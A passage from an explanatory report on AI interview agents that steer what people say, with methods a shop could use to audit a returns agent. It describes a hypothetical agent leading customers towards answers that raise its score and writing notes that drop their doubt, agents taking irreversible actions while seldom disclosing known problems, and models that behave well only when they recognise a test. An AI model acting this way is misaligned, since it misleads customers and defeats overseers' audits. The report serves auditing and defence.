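The word "confirms" also leaves unclear who mentioned the arrival first. A customer who brings it up unprompted gives much better evidence than one who merely fails to reject the agent's idea and may soon forget whose idea it was. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues that OpenTrain AI summarises, 184 people thought of ideas and developed them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. Using the chatbot made them worse at remembering who had contributed what, especially when one party had supplied the idea and the other had developed it. The same mixture can easily arise in an interview when the agent suggests damage in transit and the customer adds that the box was dented. The experiment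 tested memory for ideas, not events, so applying it to interviews is an inference, but it gives some reason to doubt that customers could later tell the shop where a detail came from.

The full transcript preserves all of this, provided that the shop keeps it and someone reads it. (Records can also keep the source of each detail; see "Designing interviews that steer less".)

### Filling in the blanks

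The form in the psychiatric intake pilot covered ten matters of fact, such as the patient's living situation, past treatment and use of alcohol. The possible answers ran from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", with "unclear/not addressed" in the middle. As mentioned earlier, the clinicians chose the middle answer for 50 per cent of fields and GPT-4o for 22 per cent. Shi and colleagues conclude that the clinicians declined to judge more often than GPT-4o did when the information was unclear.

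That conclusion may be too strong. GPT-4o also filled in a form from the transcript of each clinician's interview, and the 50 per cent matches the results of those forms exactly: 30 answers in 60 fields. The same model therefore seems to have written both sets of records, in which case much of the gap could come from the interviews themselves. GPT-4o may simply have got through more of the ten topics. (The clinicians' own forms agreed with the model's version on 87 per cent of fields.)

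The forms also contained answers on topics that nobody had raised. There were 21 from GPT-4o's ten interviews and 5 from the clinicians' six, or about two and a half times as many per interview for GPT-4o. All of them were negative, and about 95 per cent of those from GPT-4o's interviews were correct, because most patients would have said no on these topics. However, someone who reads the form can't distinguish a "no" that the patient gave from one that the model guessed.

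A returns agent could do the same with a field such as "Signs of misuse". If nobody mentioned misuse, "no" will usually be right, but it will be wrong for the customers the field is meant to identify. The intake form offered "not addressed" as an answer, so including such an option does not guarantee that a model will use it.

A good interviewer can often resolve the doubt before recording an answer. When GPT-4o asked one simulated patient about thoughts of self-harm, the patient answered "I don't know...not really" and mentioned sometimes getting tired of everything. The model then asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similarly evasive answer stayed on the subject for six turns and asked again directly when the patient found it hard to explain. GPT-4o identified a safety concern in nine of its ten interviews but obtained useful detail in only three of those nine. The clinicians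 identified a concern in three of their six interviews and obtained useful detail in two of those three.

These numbers are tiny and come from simulated patients and a model first released in 2024. Still, they suggest that a model can be better than a clinician at covering a list and worse at noticing when an answer doesn't settle the question. A returns agent that hears "it might have been" could ask what the customer saw when they opened the box. If it moves on, whoever writes the summary has to decide what the customer meant by "might".

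### Twenty summaries of a collision

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) starts with policing, where departments have begun to use AI to summarise evidence. The researchers first tested how accurate such summaries are. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the method in detail. The researchers took two animated clips of the same 25-second event, in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. The clips differ mainly in the road sign, which is a stop sign in one and a yield sign (the American "give way") in the other. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, making 20 summaries. The prompt asked for at least 300 words of factual, neutral description with no speculation or invented facts.

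| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Mistakes of any kind | 7 to 21 in every summary |
| No mention that the car hit the pedestrian | 19 of 20 summaries |
| Central details left out | 51.6% on average |
| At least one critical inaccuracy | 65% of summaries |
| Material that was not in the video | 60% of summaries |

Some summaries contained extra pedestrians or vehicles, and one stated that the pedestrian did not enter the roadway.

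Twenty summaries of two cartoonish clips don't establish a general error rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model from 2025, and summarising a video is harder than summarising a typed chat, so a returns agent built on a current model would presumably do far better. But every summary left something out, and omissions are hard to catch because there is no false sentence to object to. Someone who had never seen the clip would have read 300 fluent words about a car, a junction and a pedestrian with no reason to suspect a collision. Likewise, a note that describes the crack, the parcel and the delivery date in detail looks thorough even if it leaves out "I'm not sure".

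Asking the model for accuracy is not enough either. The prompt in this experiment did so, with little effect. PsyPost reports that in a separate comparison of chatbots' summaries of scientific research, an instruction to "avoid inaccuracies" made models nearly twice as likely to produce overgeneralised statements. Those models are now old too, and they were summarising scientific findings, not customers' recollections. But the error is closely related, because a summary that generalises a limited finding drops its qualifications, much as writing "confirms" drops "might".

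### Why the customer's approval proves little

Showing the customer the note is an obvious safeguard, but it can fail when the customer was unsure, as this one was. The agent could write, "I've recorded that your phone arrived damaged. Is that correct?" A customer who had clearly said the opposite would surely object, but an unsure customer may agree because the question is leading and appears to rest on an official record. The shop would then have a doubtful answer that looks like stronger evidence than the original reply because the customer approved it.

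Reading the note could also change what the customer remembers. In the second part of their study, Sim, Eiger and Kohno had people watch one of the two clips, then return 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it and immediately answer 12 questions about the video, each with two possible answers. Of the 331 people who completed both sessions, 328 passed the attention checks. On the key question of which sign the car had approached, people who had read an accurate summary were right 83.6 per cent of the time, and people whose summary named the wrong sign were right 44.8 per cent of the time. They still remembered the clip in general, since 96.6 per cent of answers about whether it was day or night were correct.

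The researchers edited the misleading summaries to include the wrong sign, so the experiment measured the effect of one plausible error rather than of the models' own mistakes. It doesn't show that a summary that omitted the collision would make anyone forget it.

The drop to 44.8 per cent also doesn't mean that most people's memories had changed. Both results are what we would expect if 39 per cent of people took their answer from the summary and the other 61 per cent relied on their own memory, which was right 73 per cent of the time. (An accurate summary would then give 39 + 0.73 × 61, or about 84 per cent correct, and a misleading one would give only 0.73 × 61, or about 45 per cent.) Some of the 39 per cent may have acquired a false memory. Others may never have noticed the sign and sensibly used the only information they had, because the test did not let them say "I don't know". In the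 experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, where people could answer "unsure", a misleading AI summary of an article had at most a small effect.

The distinction hardly matters to a shop that wants to know whether its note is right, because a customer who adopts the note's version is no longer an independent check on it. Sim, Eiger and Kohno draw the same conclusion about any system that relies on a "human in the loop" to correct an AI's mistakes.

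Warning people that an AI wrote the summary may not help much. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had, and that this made no difference to how many accepted the wrong sign. Neither did familiarity with AI or trust in it. People may be sceptical in principle and still absorb the content. *First Impressions* (2026) compared the influence of AI summaries with that of user reviews, and participants mostly said they preferred the reviews. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way.

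### When the altered statement is your own

People in the collision experiment read someone else's account, whereas a customer checking a case note reads one presented as their own. The customer might be better at spotting a mistake, because they know what they said, or worse, because they see no reason to doubt themselves.

Psychologists have tested this by secretly altering people's answers. In one of two online experiments from 2016, Cochran and colleagues showed people slides of a crime, asked them to pick the culprit from a set of photographs, and later told them they had made a different choice. Of the people who didn't notice, 54 per cent picked someone else when asked again, and 57 per cent of those, or about 31 per cent of everyone who missed the switch, changed in line with the false record. The researchers called the effect *memory blindness*.

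The Swedish experiment in *Self-delivered misinformation* by Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) is closer to a refund note because it concerned details of an event. Fifty-four people watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping. They then rated 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses", by marking a line that ran from "disagree" through "uncertain" to "agree". While one experimenter chatted with the participant, another used hidden stickers to change three answers. The first experimenter then went through the form aloud and asked the participant to explain their answers, including the altered ones.

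Participants accepted 39 per cent of the altered answers and corrected the rest, and 72 per cent of participants accepted at least one. A few minutes later, they filled in a new questionnaire about the film. Where they had accepted an alteration, their new answer moved towards it 68 per cent of the time. They changed only 19 per cent of the unaltered answers.

Only three people said during the discussion that the answers weren't theirs, and five more voiced suspicions at the end. The others who made corrections assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the line, and one apologised for being sloppy. When people moved a mark back, 64 per cent of the corrected marks were closer to the false answer than the original marks had been, though usually only slightly. Customers who find an error in a note may also blame themselves and ask for a smaller change than is needed.

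The alterations people corrected were also larger on average, at 60 millimetres on a 96-millimetre line, compared with 49 for the ones they accepted. If the same holds for words, customers will catch a change from "I dropped it" to "it arrived cracked" more often than a change from "it might have been cracked" to "it was cracked".

The experiment probably exaggerates how long the effect lasts, because people answered the second questionnaire almost immediately after defending the false answers aloud. It also counted a shift from "no" to "don't know" as a change towards the altered answer. *Self-delivered misinformation* also reviews studies by other researchers that found very different acceptance rates. People accepted 41 per cent of switched photographs of strangers they had briefly talked to, but the rate was at most 6 per cent in later experiments with filmed crimes, and it was also low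 in the rule-breaking experiment described earlier. So 39 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often customers would approve a false note.

Pre-filled forms raise the same problem even without trickery. Some long-running surveys remind people of last year's answer and ask if it still applies. This saves time and avoids spurious changes, such as a nurse being recorded as a "healthcare worker" the next year without having changed jobs. But people only have to explain themselves if they disagree, so a "yes" can mean that the answer is right, that it is close enough, or that the person wants to finish the survey. A refund note is worse in one respect, because a customer who corrects "confirms" to "isn't sure" may lose the refund.

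There seems to be no published experiment on how often people approve an AI interviewer's wrong summary of what they told it. Such an experiment would need little more than a transcript, a summary with a known error and a button to approve the summary.

### What agents do with a customer's claim

Once the customer has approved the note, another AI agent may decide whether to grant the refund. Models often agree with what users say in conversation. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents believe whatever users tell them, using requests that a database could contradict, and found mixed results.

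In one set of tasks, a user asked an agent to do something irreversible, such as delete a folder, and the folder's record showed one item in it. Sometimes the user added "It is empty." The main results cover the 27 older agents that acted in at least 80 per cent of runs when the claim was true.

| | Folder really empty | Folder contains one item |
|---|---|---|
| User doesn't mention whether it is empty | Agent deletes it in 83% of runs | 67% |
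| User states that it is empty | 95% | 28% |

A false "It is empty" made agents much less likely to delete the folder, so they were not simply accepting what users told them. Stating the claim widened the gap between the two columns from 16 points to 67, and 29 of the 31 older agents that ran these tasks became more selective in this way. They also looked inside the folder about three times as often when the claim was false. The user's statement evidently gave them something specific to check.

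A different kind of claim had the opposite effect. When a user asked an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, the search results showed one reservation but gave the total as two. Adding "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" raised the share of runs in which agents cancelled the visible reservation from 65 to 78 per cent. These figures are averages for the 18 agents that reliably acted when there was only one reservation. Across all 31 agents, the rise was smaller and could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the older agents checked claims about the record they were about to change, but trusted claims about other records unless those records were in view.

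The newest models in the study, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did better. They never acted on a false claim that a record was empty, and whenever a search showed a second reservation, they looked it up and cancelled neither reservation. But their caution depended on some sign of a problem in the data. When the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they cancelled it in at least 93 per cent of runs.

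A shop handling a refund for a cracked screen rarely has a record that can confirm the customer's claim. If it has a photograph of the phone taken at the depot, an agent can compare the claim with that. Without one, a phone that arrived cracked and a phone that the customer dropped look identical in the shop's records. Zhao and colleagues prove that when everything an agent can look up is the same in two situations, it must act equally often in both until it asks the user something. A more intelligent agent has the same limitation. The shop therefore has to rely on customers' answers to refund the right people, and losing an "I'm not sure" makes those decisions less reliable.

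Zhao and colleagues also propose a standard for when an agent may act on an unsettled claim. It may ask the user, as long as it presents the matter as undecided and the user then decides it. The question "So it arrived cracked, didn't it?" arguably fails the first condition, and the answer "it might have been" fails the second. Or the agent may act and tell the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The older agents seldom did this properly. When the researchers made the action reversible for 13 of them, 12 went ahead despite the report of a second record, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

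The agents in these experiments had independent records to consult. By contrast, a refund agent that looks up the phone will find "Damaged on arrival: yes", an entry that repeats the customer's claim but leaves out the customer's doubt. The agent may then conclude that the shop's own data support the claim.

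## How to audit an AI interviewer for steering

The phone shop can't tell from its refund records whether its returns agent steers customers, because the agent wrote those records. An auditor needs the chats, independent knowledge of what happened to at least some of the phones, and permission to change how the shop scores the agent. With these, the auditor can run several checks, though each can miss some steering.

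| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript coding | How often the agent leads, and towards which answer | Whether the questions misled anyone |
| Known-facts test | How many people report something false | Why they do |
| Reversed-stake test | Whether the score causes the false reports | A stake that comes from training |
| Second interviews | Answers that people withdraw under neutral questioning | False answers that people now believe |
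| Independent records | False reports from real customers | Cases without a record |
| Questions-only test | Questions that vary with the recorded answer | An agent that leads everyone the same way |

The known-facts and reversed-stake tests suit an agent that hasn't gone into service yet. The last three checks need real customers.

### Coding the transcripts

For each question the agent asks and each reaction it gives to a reply, a coder should record the type and the answer it favours, which may be "arrived cracked", "I dropped it" or neither. The coder should also note who first mentioned each detail that ends up in the record.

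Suppose a customer mentions only a crack. The agent asks whether the box looked damaged, the customer replies "a bit, maybe", and the case note reads "parcel damaged in transit". The agent's question is option-posing and favours the explanation that the item arrived damaged. The agent first mentioned the box, and nobody in the chat mentioned transit. A count of suggestive questions would not include this one, but the coder's notes show that the explanation came from the agent.

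Coders can also mark which of the points a customer raises the agent follows up on. This would reveal an agent that asks only open questions but always asks them about the dented parcel.

*Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers* uses a simple set of question types that an auditor could borrow: recall-based, option-posing, leading, and "do you know" or "do you remember". It classes "I wonder what made his hands all wet?" as leading, a question that a coder looking only for endings like "didn't it?" would miss. Human coders using this kind of scheme reached a kappa of 0.85 on 6,653 questions that interviewers and lawyers had asked children in abuse cases.

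Kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa matters here because leading questions are rare. If 4 questions in 100 are leading, a program that labels every question neutral will agree with a perfect coder 96 per cent of the time, and its kappa will be 0.

Coding thousands of chats by hand is expensive, so most auditors will want a program to do it. Early programs were mediocre. The editorial *Technological solutions helping to train specialists' interviewing skills* describes one that agreed with human operators 72 per cent of the time on whether a question was of a recommended type, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Language models do better, but not on everything. In *What do you say?* (2025), GPT-4o labelled closed questions about as consistently as people, but it fell short of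 the researchers' threshold (a kappa of 0.7) on follow-up, process and reframing questions, so a person coded those. Recognising a follow-up depends on the earlier messages. So does identifying who first mentioned a detail, so that label probably needs human checking too.

Ivey and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge of interviewer behaviour, including leading questions. Three people with experience of qualitative research coded the same excerpts. On a measure of agreement similar to kappa, the experts scored between 0.62 and 0.70 when compared with one another, and the model scored between 0.60 and 0.80 when compared with their median rating. The model was therefore about as good as another expert, but the experts agreed only moderately.

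Even a good program will raise many false alarms. Suppose 40 of 1,000 questions are leading, and the program catches 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 3 per cent of the rest. It will flag 32 leading questions and 29 neutral ones, so nearly half of its flags will be wrong. Two people should therefore code a random sample that includes questions the program passed as neutral. They shouldn't know how the shop was scoring the agent in each chat, since anyone who knows which answer raises the agent's score will tend to see pushes towards it.

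### The known-facts test

In a *known-facts test*, the auditor knows the truth about each person the agent interviews, so the auditor can count false confirmations. The experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which children described a video, was a test of this kind, although the interviewer had no stake in the answers.

For the returns agent, the shop could pay volunteers to try out six phones each. Some phones come out of the box with a hairline crack, and the volunteers crack the others in a drop test. The auditor photographs every phone at each stage. A few days later, the agent interviews each volunteer about one of the phones. Hardly anyone would forget how they broke a single phone, but with six to remember, some volunteers should be unsure enough for a suggestion to sway them. The auditor can set the difficulty by running a pilot with a neutral questionnaire. If nobody makes a mistake,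 the task is probably too easy to reveal steering, and if half of the volunteers do, they are guessing.

The auditor should calculate two error rates:

- **False confirmations:** of the people whose phone did not arrive cracked, the share who say it did.
- **Missed true reports:** of the people whose phone did arrive cracked, the share who don't say so.

A single accuracy figure would not distinguish false confirmations from missed reports. In the invented example from earlier, a leading question made the records more accurate when 90 per cent of phones arrived cracked, but it also multiplied the rate of false confirmations by six. Counting only false confirmations would also be misleading, because an agent that talked everyone out of a refund would get a perfect score. "I'm not sure" needs its own column because, when the phone arrived cracked, it is a missed report but a much smaller failure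 than "I dropped it".

Scoring the volunteer's reply and the agent's note separately also helps, since the note can be false when the reply was only doubtful.

A high rate of false confirmations shows that the interviews produce false records, but it doesn't identify the cause. The agent might be trying to raise its score or sympathising with everyone, or the volunteers might have bad memories. To measure how many errors come from memory alone, auditors can give another group a neutral questionnaire instead of an interview.

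### The reversed-stake test

To find out whether the score causes the steering, the auditor runs a *reversed-stake test*, which repeats the known-facts test with different rewards. One version of the agent earns a point when the customer says the phone arrived cracked, another earns a point when the customer says they dropped it, and a third earns nothing either way. Everything else stays the same, including the model, the phones and the refund rule.

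The auditor shouldn't put the same volunteer through all three interviews, because the first could change what they remember in the later ones. Randomly assigning each volunteer to one version of the agent gives every version a similar mix of people and facts.

All three sets of instructions should mention both answers, in the same words as far as possible. Otherwise, an agent that reads "you earn a point if the phone arrived cracked" might bring up the phone's arrival just because the instructions mention it, and the auditor would mistake this for an effect of the reward.

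Here are some invented results for volunteers who dropped their phones. The percentages are the shares who falsely said that the phone arrived cracked.

| Reward for "arrived cracked" | Reward for "I dropped it" | No reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 10% | The stake makes the agent steer |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | Poor interviewing, or a memory task that is too hard |
| 30% | 5% | 30% | The agent suggests arrival anyway, and a reward for the opposite answer suppresses the habit |
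| 5% | 5% | 5% | No sign of steering |

Because the auditor assigned volunteers at random and changed only the reward, a large difference between the groups must come from the reward or from chance. If the rate stays at 30 per cent both when the auditor removes the reward and when they reverse it, the reward can't be the cause. The agent is then a bad interviewer whose errors happen to favour a shop with a satisfaction score, and better instructions might be enough to fix it.

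The third row shows why an audit should include a group with no reward. An auditor who compared only the two rewarded groups would conclude that rewarding "arrived cracked" caused the problem.

Volunteers whose phones arrived cracked provide a second test, since some of them may falsely say "I dropped it". If the reward influences the agent, these errors should be most common when the agent earns a point for them. If both kinds of error are most common when they earn the agent a point, it is hard to think of an explanation other than the reward.

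Auditors can then use the coded transcripts to find where the steering happens. If the questions change with the reward, the agent steers through its questions. If the questions and replies look alike in all three groups but the notes differ, it steers when it writes the record.

A point for each answer is a more direct incentive than most agents have, so an auditor should also run the test with the shop's actual instructions. If the incentive comes from training, changing the instructions won't remove it. To test for it, someone would have to train two copies of the model on opposite rewards, or compare the agent with a copy from before the training. Usually only the company that made the model can do this.

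### How many people to interview

The number depends mostly on the size of the effect the auditor wants to detect. The usual standard is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means that the test will detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five, and will report a difference that isn't there one time in 20. If the two groups have true rates of p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

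n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

| False confirmations in one group | In the other group | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | about 35 |
| 5% | 20% | about 75 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |
| 5% | 10% | about 435 |

Only people for whom the claim is false count towards these numbers, because nobody else can falsely confirm it. If half of the phones arrive cracked, the shop needs 70 volunteers per group to distinguish 5 from 30 per cent, and 870 to distinguish 5 from 10, or 210 and 2,610 in total for three groups. The volunteers whose phones arrived cracked are still useful, because they could falsely say "I dropped it". Each volunteer should contribute only one answer, even after trying six phones, because answers from the same person are not independent.

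The formula is an approximation and is least accurate for the smallest groups. Five per cent of 35 people is fewer than two, and a more exact calculation gives a little over 40 people instead of 35. An auditor who tests both false claims should also apply a stricter standard to each, because two tests give two chances of a false alarm. Testing each at the 2.5 per cent level raises the number of people needed from 435 to about 525.

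A small audit can detect an agent that steers users often, but it can't show that an agent rarely does. With 35 people per group, it would miss an increase in false confirmations from 5 to 10 per cent nearly nine times in ten. Even if none of the 35 falsely confirmed anything, the true rate could be as high as 8 per cent. At that rate, a shop that handles 100,000 claims a year from people who dropped their phones would get 8,000 false confirmations.

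### What simulated customers are good for

Thousands of volunteers are expensive, so an auditor can have a language model play the customer instead. The auditor can then put exactly the same customer through all three versions of the agent, which is impossible with a person.

Simulation works well for studying the agent's questions. Ivey and colleagues tested five AI interviewers on real and simulated participants and found that the two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures, and at least 0.74 on each measure of interviewer behaviour, including leading questions. An auditor could therefore use simulated customers to find out which of several agents asks the most leading questions, although none of the interviewers in the study had a stake in the answers.

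The simulated customer's replies may be less realistic. The simulated participants varied in six traits, including memory and willingness to disclose things, but suggestibility wasn't one of them. They also spoke up more when a question made them uncomfortable. They said things like "I don't really want to get into it", and the interviewer moved on, while real participants often kept quiet and complained in a survey afterwards. A simulated customer might likewise stop pressure that a real one would put up with.

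*Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* shows what a simulated known-facts test can measure. In the study, language models questioned child avatars, which chose from prepared answers according to the type of question, and the researchers counted the relevant and incorrect details the models obtained. The number of incorrect details therefore depends partly on the interviewer's questions and partly on how the programmers made the avatars respond to leading questions.

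A language model playing a customer has no such fixed rule, and its reactions can differ from a person's. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user said, and had models write the user's next message. Another model judged whether the chatbot had been right. The table shows the share of users who pushed back, meaning they doubted or rejected what the chatbot said or insisted on their own view.

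| What the chatbot did | Real users | GPT-6 Luna playing the user |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, correctly | 19% | 21% |
| Challenged the user, incorrectly | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsed the user's view, correctly | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsed the user's view, incorrectly | 12% | 58% |

Real users reacted mainly to whether the chatbot agreed with them, while GPT-6 Luna, when simulating users, reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right and sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. An audit for steering depends on what customers do when the agent says something false, which is when the simulated users differed most from real ones. If the same holds for returns, simulated customers will reject false suggestions that real customers would accept, and the agent will look safer than it is.

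That is an inference, because the conversations concerned opinions and arguments, not memories. Results also vary between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 were more like real users in that they pushed back more after a challenge than after an endorsement, but they did so far too often, up to half the time after a challenge. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real replies didn't make it more sensitive to disagreement. Huang recommends measuring this sensitivity for each simulator.

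An audit can't measure false confirmations using simulated customers who are told to stick to a list of facts, because that makes them about as resistant to suggestion as a customer can be. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers such lists for service tasks like refunds and insurance claims, and checked that they stuck to them. They told the model playing the customer to accept only suggestions that fitted its facts or the conversation so far, and to say "I don't know" if it had no answer. They did not try to simulate customers who misremember. Their design is sensible for testing whether an agent can process a refund.

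The simulated customers still gave some ungrounded replies, which contradicted the available evidence or made an important claim without support. Two models checked 19,390 replies and labelled 6.3 per cent as ungrounded. Two people then reviewed 60 of the ungrounded labels and 60 of the grounded ones. One confirmed only 32 of the ungrounded labels and the other only 30, but both agreed with all 60 grounded labels. The ungrounded share ranged from 0.4 per cent with one assistant to 23.9 per cent with another, so the way an assistant talks may affect how often a simulated customer makes things up. An auditor comparing two assistants would have trouble separating this effect from steering.

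The definition of "grounded" has a worse problem. The available evidence included everything the assistant had said, so a customer's claim could count as grounded because the assistant said it first. Suppose the customer's facts mention a crack but not when it appeared. The assistant asks "So it arrived cracked, didn't it?", and the customer says yes. The check would pass this reply, although an audit for steering should flag it. If the customer's facts included having dropped the phone, the same reply would contradict them, and the check should catch it. Simulated customers therefore need a definite fact about every claim the assistant might suggest, and the auditor must judge their replies against those facts alone.

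General tests of simulated users may not expose an overly agreeable one. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as a changed goal or a tendency to favour one agent. Three existing sets of tests each detected only five or six of them. Simulated users told to accept broken work even got higher combined scores on these tests than normal ones. The researchers' own tests detected all ten faults, but the researchers had also chosen the faults.

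Simulated customers can help an auditor refine the instructions, reject bad agents and spot leading questions before paying volunteers. The final measurement needs real people, because it depends on how memory and politeness affect their answers, and no simulator has yet matched people in this respect.

### Checking real customers

Once the agent is in service, the shop seldom knows what really happened, but it can ask customers again. A second interviewer, who knows neither the first answer nor the agent's score, contacts a random sample of customers and starts with "Tell me what happened with the phone." The shop should promise that nothing they say will affect their refund, because otherwise anyone who has given a false answer has a good reason to repeat it.

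People change their answers for many reasons, so the auditor should look at the direction of the changes. Suppose that when 1,000 customers are re-interviewed, 90 withdraw the claim that their phone arrived cracked and 30 make it for the first time. If the two interviews were equally good, random errors would produce about the same number of changes in each direction. The surplus of 60 suggests that something in the first interview led customers to say the phone arrived cracked. It may have been the agent or the customers' wish for a refund. To separate the two, the shop could have another random group make their original claim on a neutral form, with the same refund available, and then re-interview that group too.

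Second interviews will underestimate the effect of steering because they miss false answers that customers now believe. They are best held soon after the first, since a suggestion that someone initially rejects can resurface as a memory months later, as apparently happened with some of the Dutch soldiers. The second interviewer also has to avoid introducing details, because doing so will add to the errors the audit is meant to find.

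Independent records don't rely on memory. The shop could photograph a random sample of phones just before delivery, hide the photographs from the agent during the chat, and compare them with the agent's notes. The sample has to be random because a depot that photographs only expensive phones will learn little about cheap ones. To be independent, the records also can't include anything the agent wrote.

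If 2 per cent of buyers report a crack, and 60 per cent of those buyers' phones were intact on arrival, the shop would need to photograph about 36,000 phones to obtain 435 cases in which a false confirmation was possible. It may be cheaper to have volunteers with phones whose condition is known contact the live agent, as shops already do with mystery shoppers.

### Predicting the answer from the questions

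Another check needs only chats and records. It adapts a finding from *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), in which Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues used three collections of interviews to train programs to tell from transcripts which participants were depressed. Programs given only the interviewer's words often did as well as programs given only the participants' words, or better. On a set of Italian interviews, one type of program scored 0.79 out of 1 with the participants' words and 0.98 with the interviewer's. Results on new interviews were more mixed, and in one case the score was 0.68 with the participants' words and only 0.53 with the interviewer's.

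In two of the collections, the programs relied on questions such as "Do you still go to therapy now?" followed by "Do you feel therapy is useful?" An interviewer asks the second question only if the answer to the first is yes, so asking it reveals that answer even if the interviewer has done nothing wrong.

This method is a proposed way to look for steering, not an established test. The auditor would delete everything the customers wrote, train a program on some of the chats to predict the recorded answer from the agent's messages, and test it on the rest. If the program does no better than always guessing the most common answer, the agent probably isn't asking different questions of customers who end up with different records. If it does much better, the auditor would need to find out why.

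The explanation will often be innocent, as it was in the depression interviews. If a customer says the parcel was dented, the agent will naturally ask about it, and the customer will probably go on to say that the phone arrived cracked. The auditor can remove most such cases by cutting off each chat before the customer mentions the delivery or an accident. If the agent's earlier messages still predict the record, the agent may be choosing its questions according to the customer's tone or the price of the phone. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, models learned to treat gullible users differently, and this test might expose such behaviour when an average over all chats would hide it. But a type of phone that often arrives damaged could also produce the pattern without any steering.

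The test misses steering that is the same for every customer. An agent that always asks "So it arrived cracked, didn't it?" will pass, because a question that never varies can't predict anything. Transcript coding would catch that agent immediately.

### Why complaints are not enough

A shop that waits for customers to complain instead of running an audit may miss some steering, because people don't always notice manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one not, in 11 situations and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Participants noticed unrequested product recommendations 91 per cent of the time, but excessive flattery only 50 per cent and needlessly long conversations 56 per cent.

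The paper reports an overall rate of 82.9 per cent, but it also reports that people recognised about 7.5 of the 11 patterns on average, which would be 68 per cent. The rates for individual patterns seem to fit the lower figure better.

Either figure is probably too optimistic for a returns desk. A customer sees only one conversation, has no neutral version to compare it with, and isn't asked whether it feels manipulative. Everyone in the study was under 30, used chatbots regularly, and had an hour or more to think about the replies. Even so, some took praise and agreement as ordinary politeness. One called it "heart-warming" when a chatbot congratulated a user for giving up their medication. Most customers would surely think an agent was being kind if it said "how disappointing, to open a new phone and find it cracked!"

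Complaints also tend to reveal only the steering that hurts customers. A customer whom the agent talks into saying "I dropped it" loses a refund and may object, but one talked into saying "it arrived cracked" gets a refund and has no reason to complain. If the shop scores its agent on customer satisfaction, steering may well reduce complaints.

Complaints are still worth reading. A short survey after the chat will bring in more of them, since the real participants in Ivey and colleagues' interviews were more willing to object in a survey afterward than to the interviewer. But the shop can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that the agent is neutral.

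### When the agent recognises the test

An agent that detects it is being tested might ask neutral questions whatever the reward, even if it usually steers users. The reversed-stake test would then show no difference between the groups.

According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did. The independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that, because of this awareness, low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly states that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

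An agent's suspicion that it is being tested mainly makes good results less reliable. If the agent steers people despite that suspicion, the auditor has still found steering. But a clean result might mean only that the agent recognised the test. A reversed-stake test can be easy to recognise because few real shops give an agent a point every time a customer says "I dropped it", and because a run of customers who all cracked a phone within the same week looks suspicious.

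The auditor can make the test less obvious by using the shop's real instructions, changing only the line about the score, and mixing the volunteers in with ordinary customers. The auditor can also compare the coded test transcripts with transcripts of similar live chats. If the agent asks 1 leading question in 100 during the test and 6 in 100 with real customers, the auditor should disregard the test result and rely on second interviews and photographs.

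## Designing interviews that steer less

If an audit shows that the returns agent steers customers, the phone shop can change what the agent gains from each answer, how it asks its questions, or how it writes the record. Nobody appears to have tested any of these changes on an interviewer with a stake in the answer. The evidence comes from simulated users, witnesses to filmed events and a toy problem on a grid, and some of the changes have only been proposed.

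| Measure | Step it acts on | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the interviewer from whoever benefits | Stake | Proposal | The interviewer may not know which details matter |
| Reward true answers | Stake | Tested on simulated users whom nobody could mislead | Needs people whose facts the shop knows |
| Score the answer the agent would have got without steering | Stake | Tested on a small grid | Someone has to define a neutral question in advance |
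| Begin with free recall | Question | Tested on witnesses, but not against steering | Takes longer and may miss the key detail |
| Offer balanced options and "I'm not sure" | Question | Professional rules | Leaves some claims unsettled |
| Acknowledge every answer in the same way | Feedback | Indirect, from an experiment with misleading feedback | A colder conversation |
| Use approved questions or a guide | Question | Tested on simulated patients | Can miss what the person needs to say |
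| Keep the person's words and the source of each detail | Record | Professional rules | Longer records |

### Removing the stake

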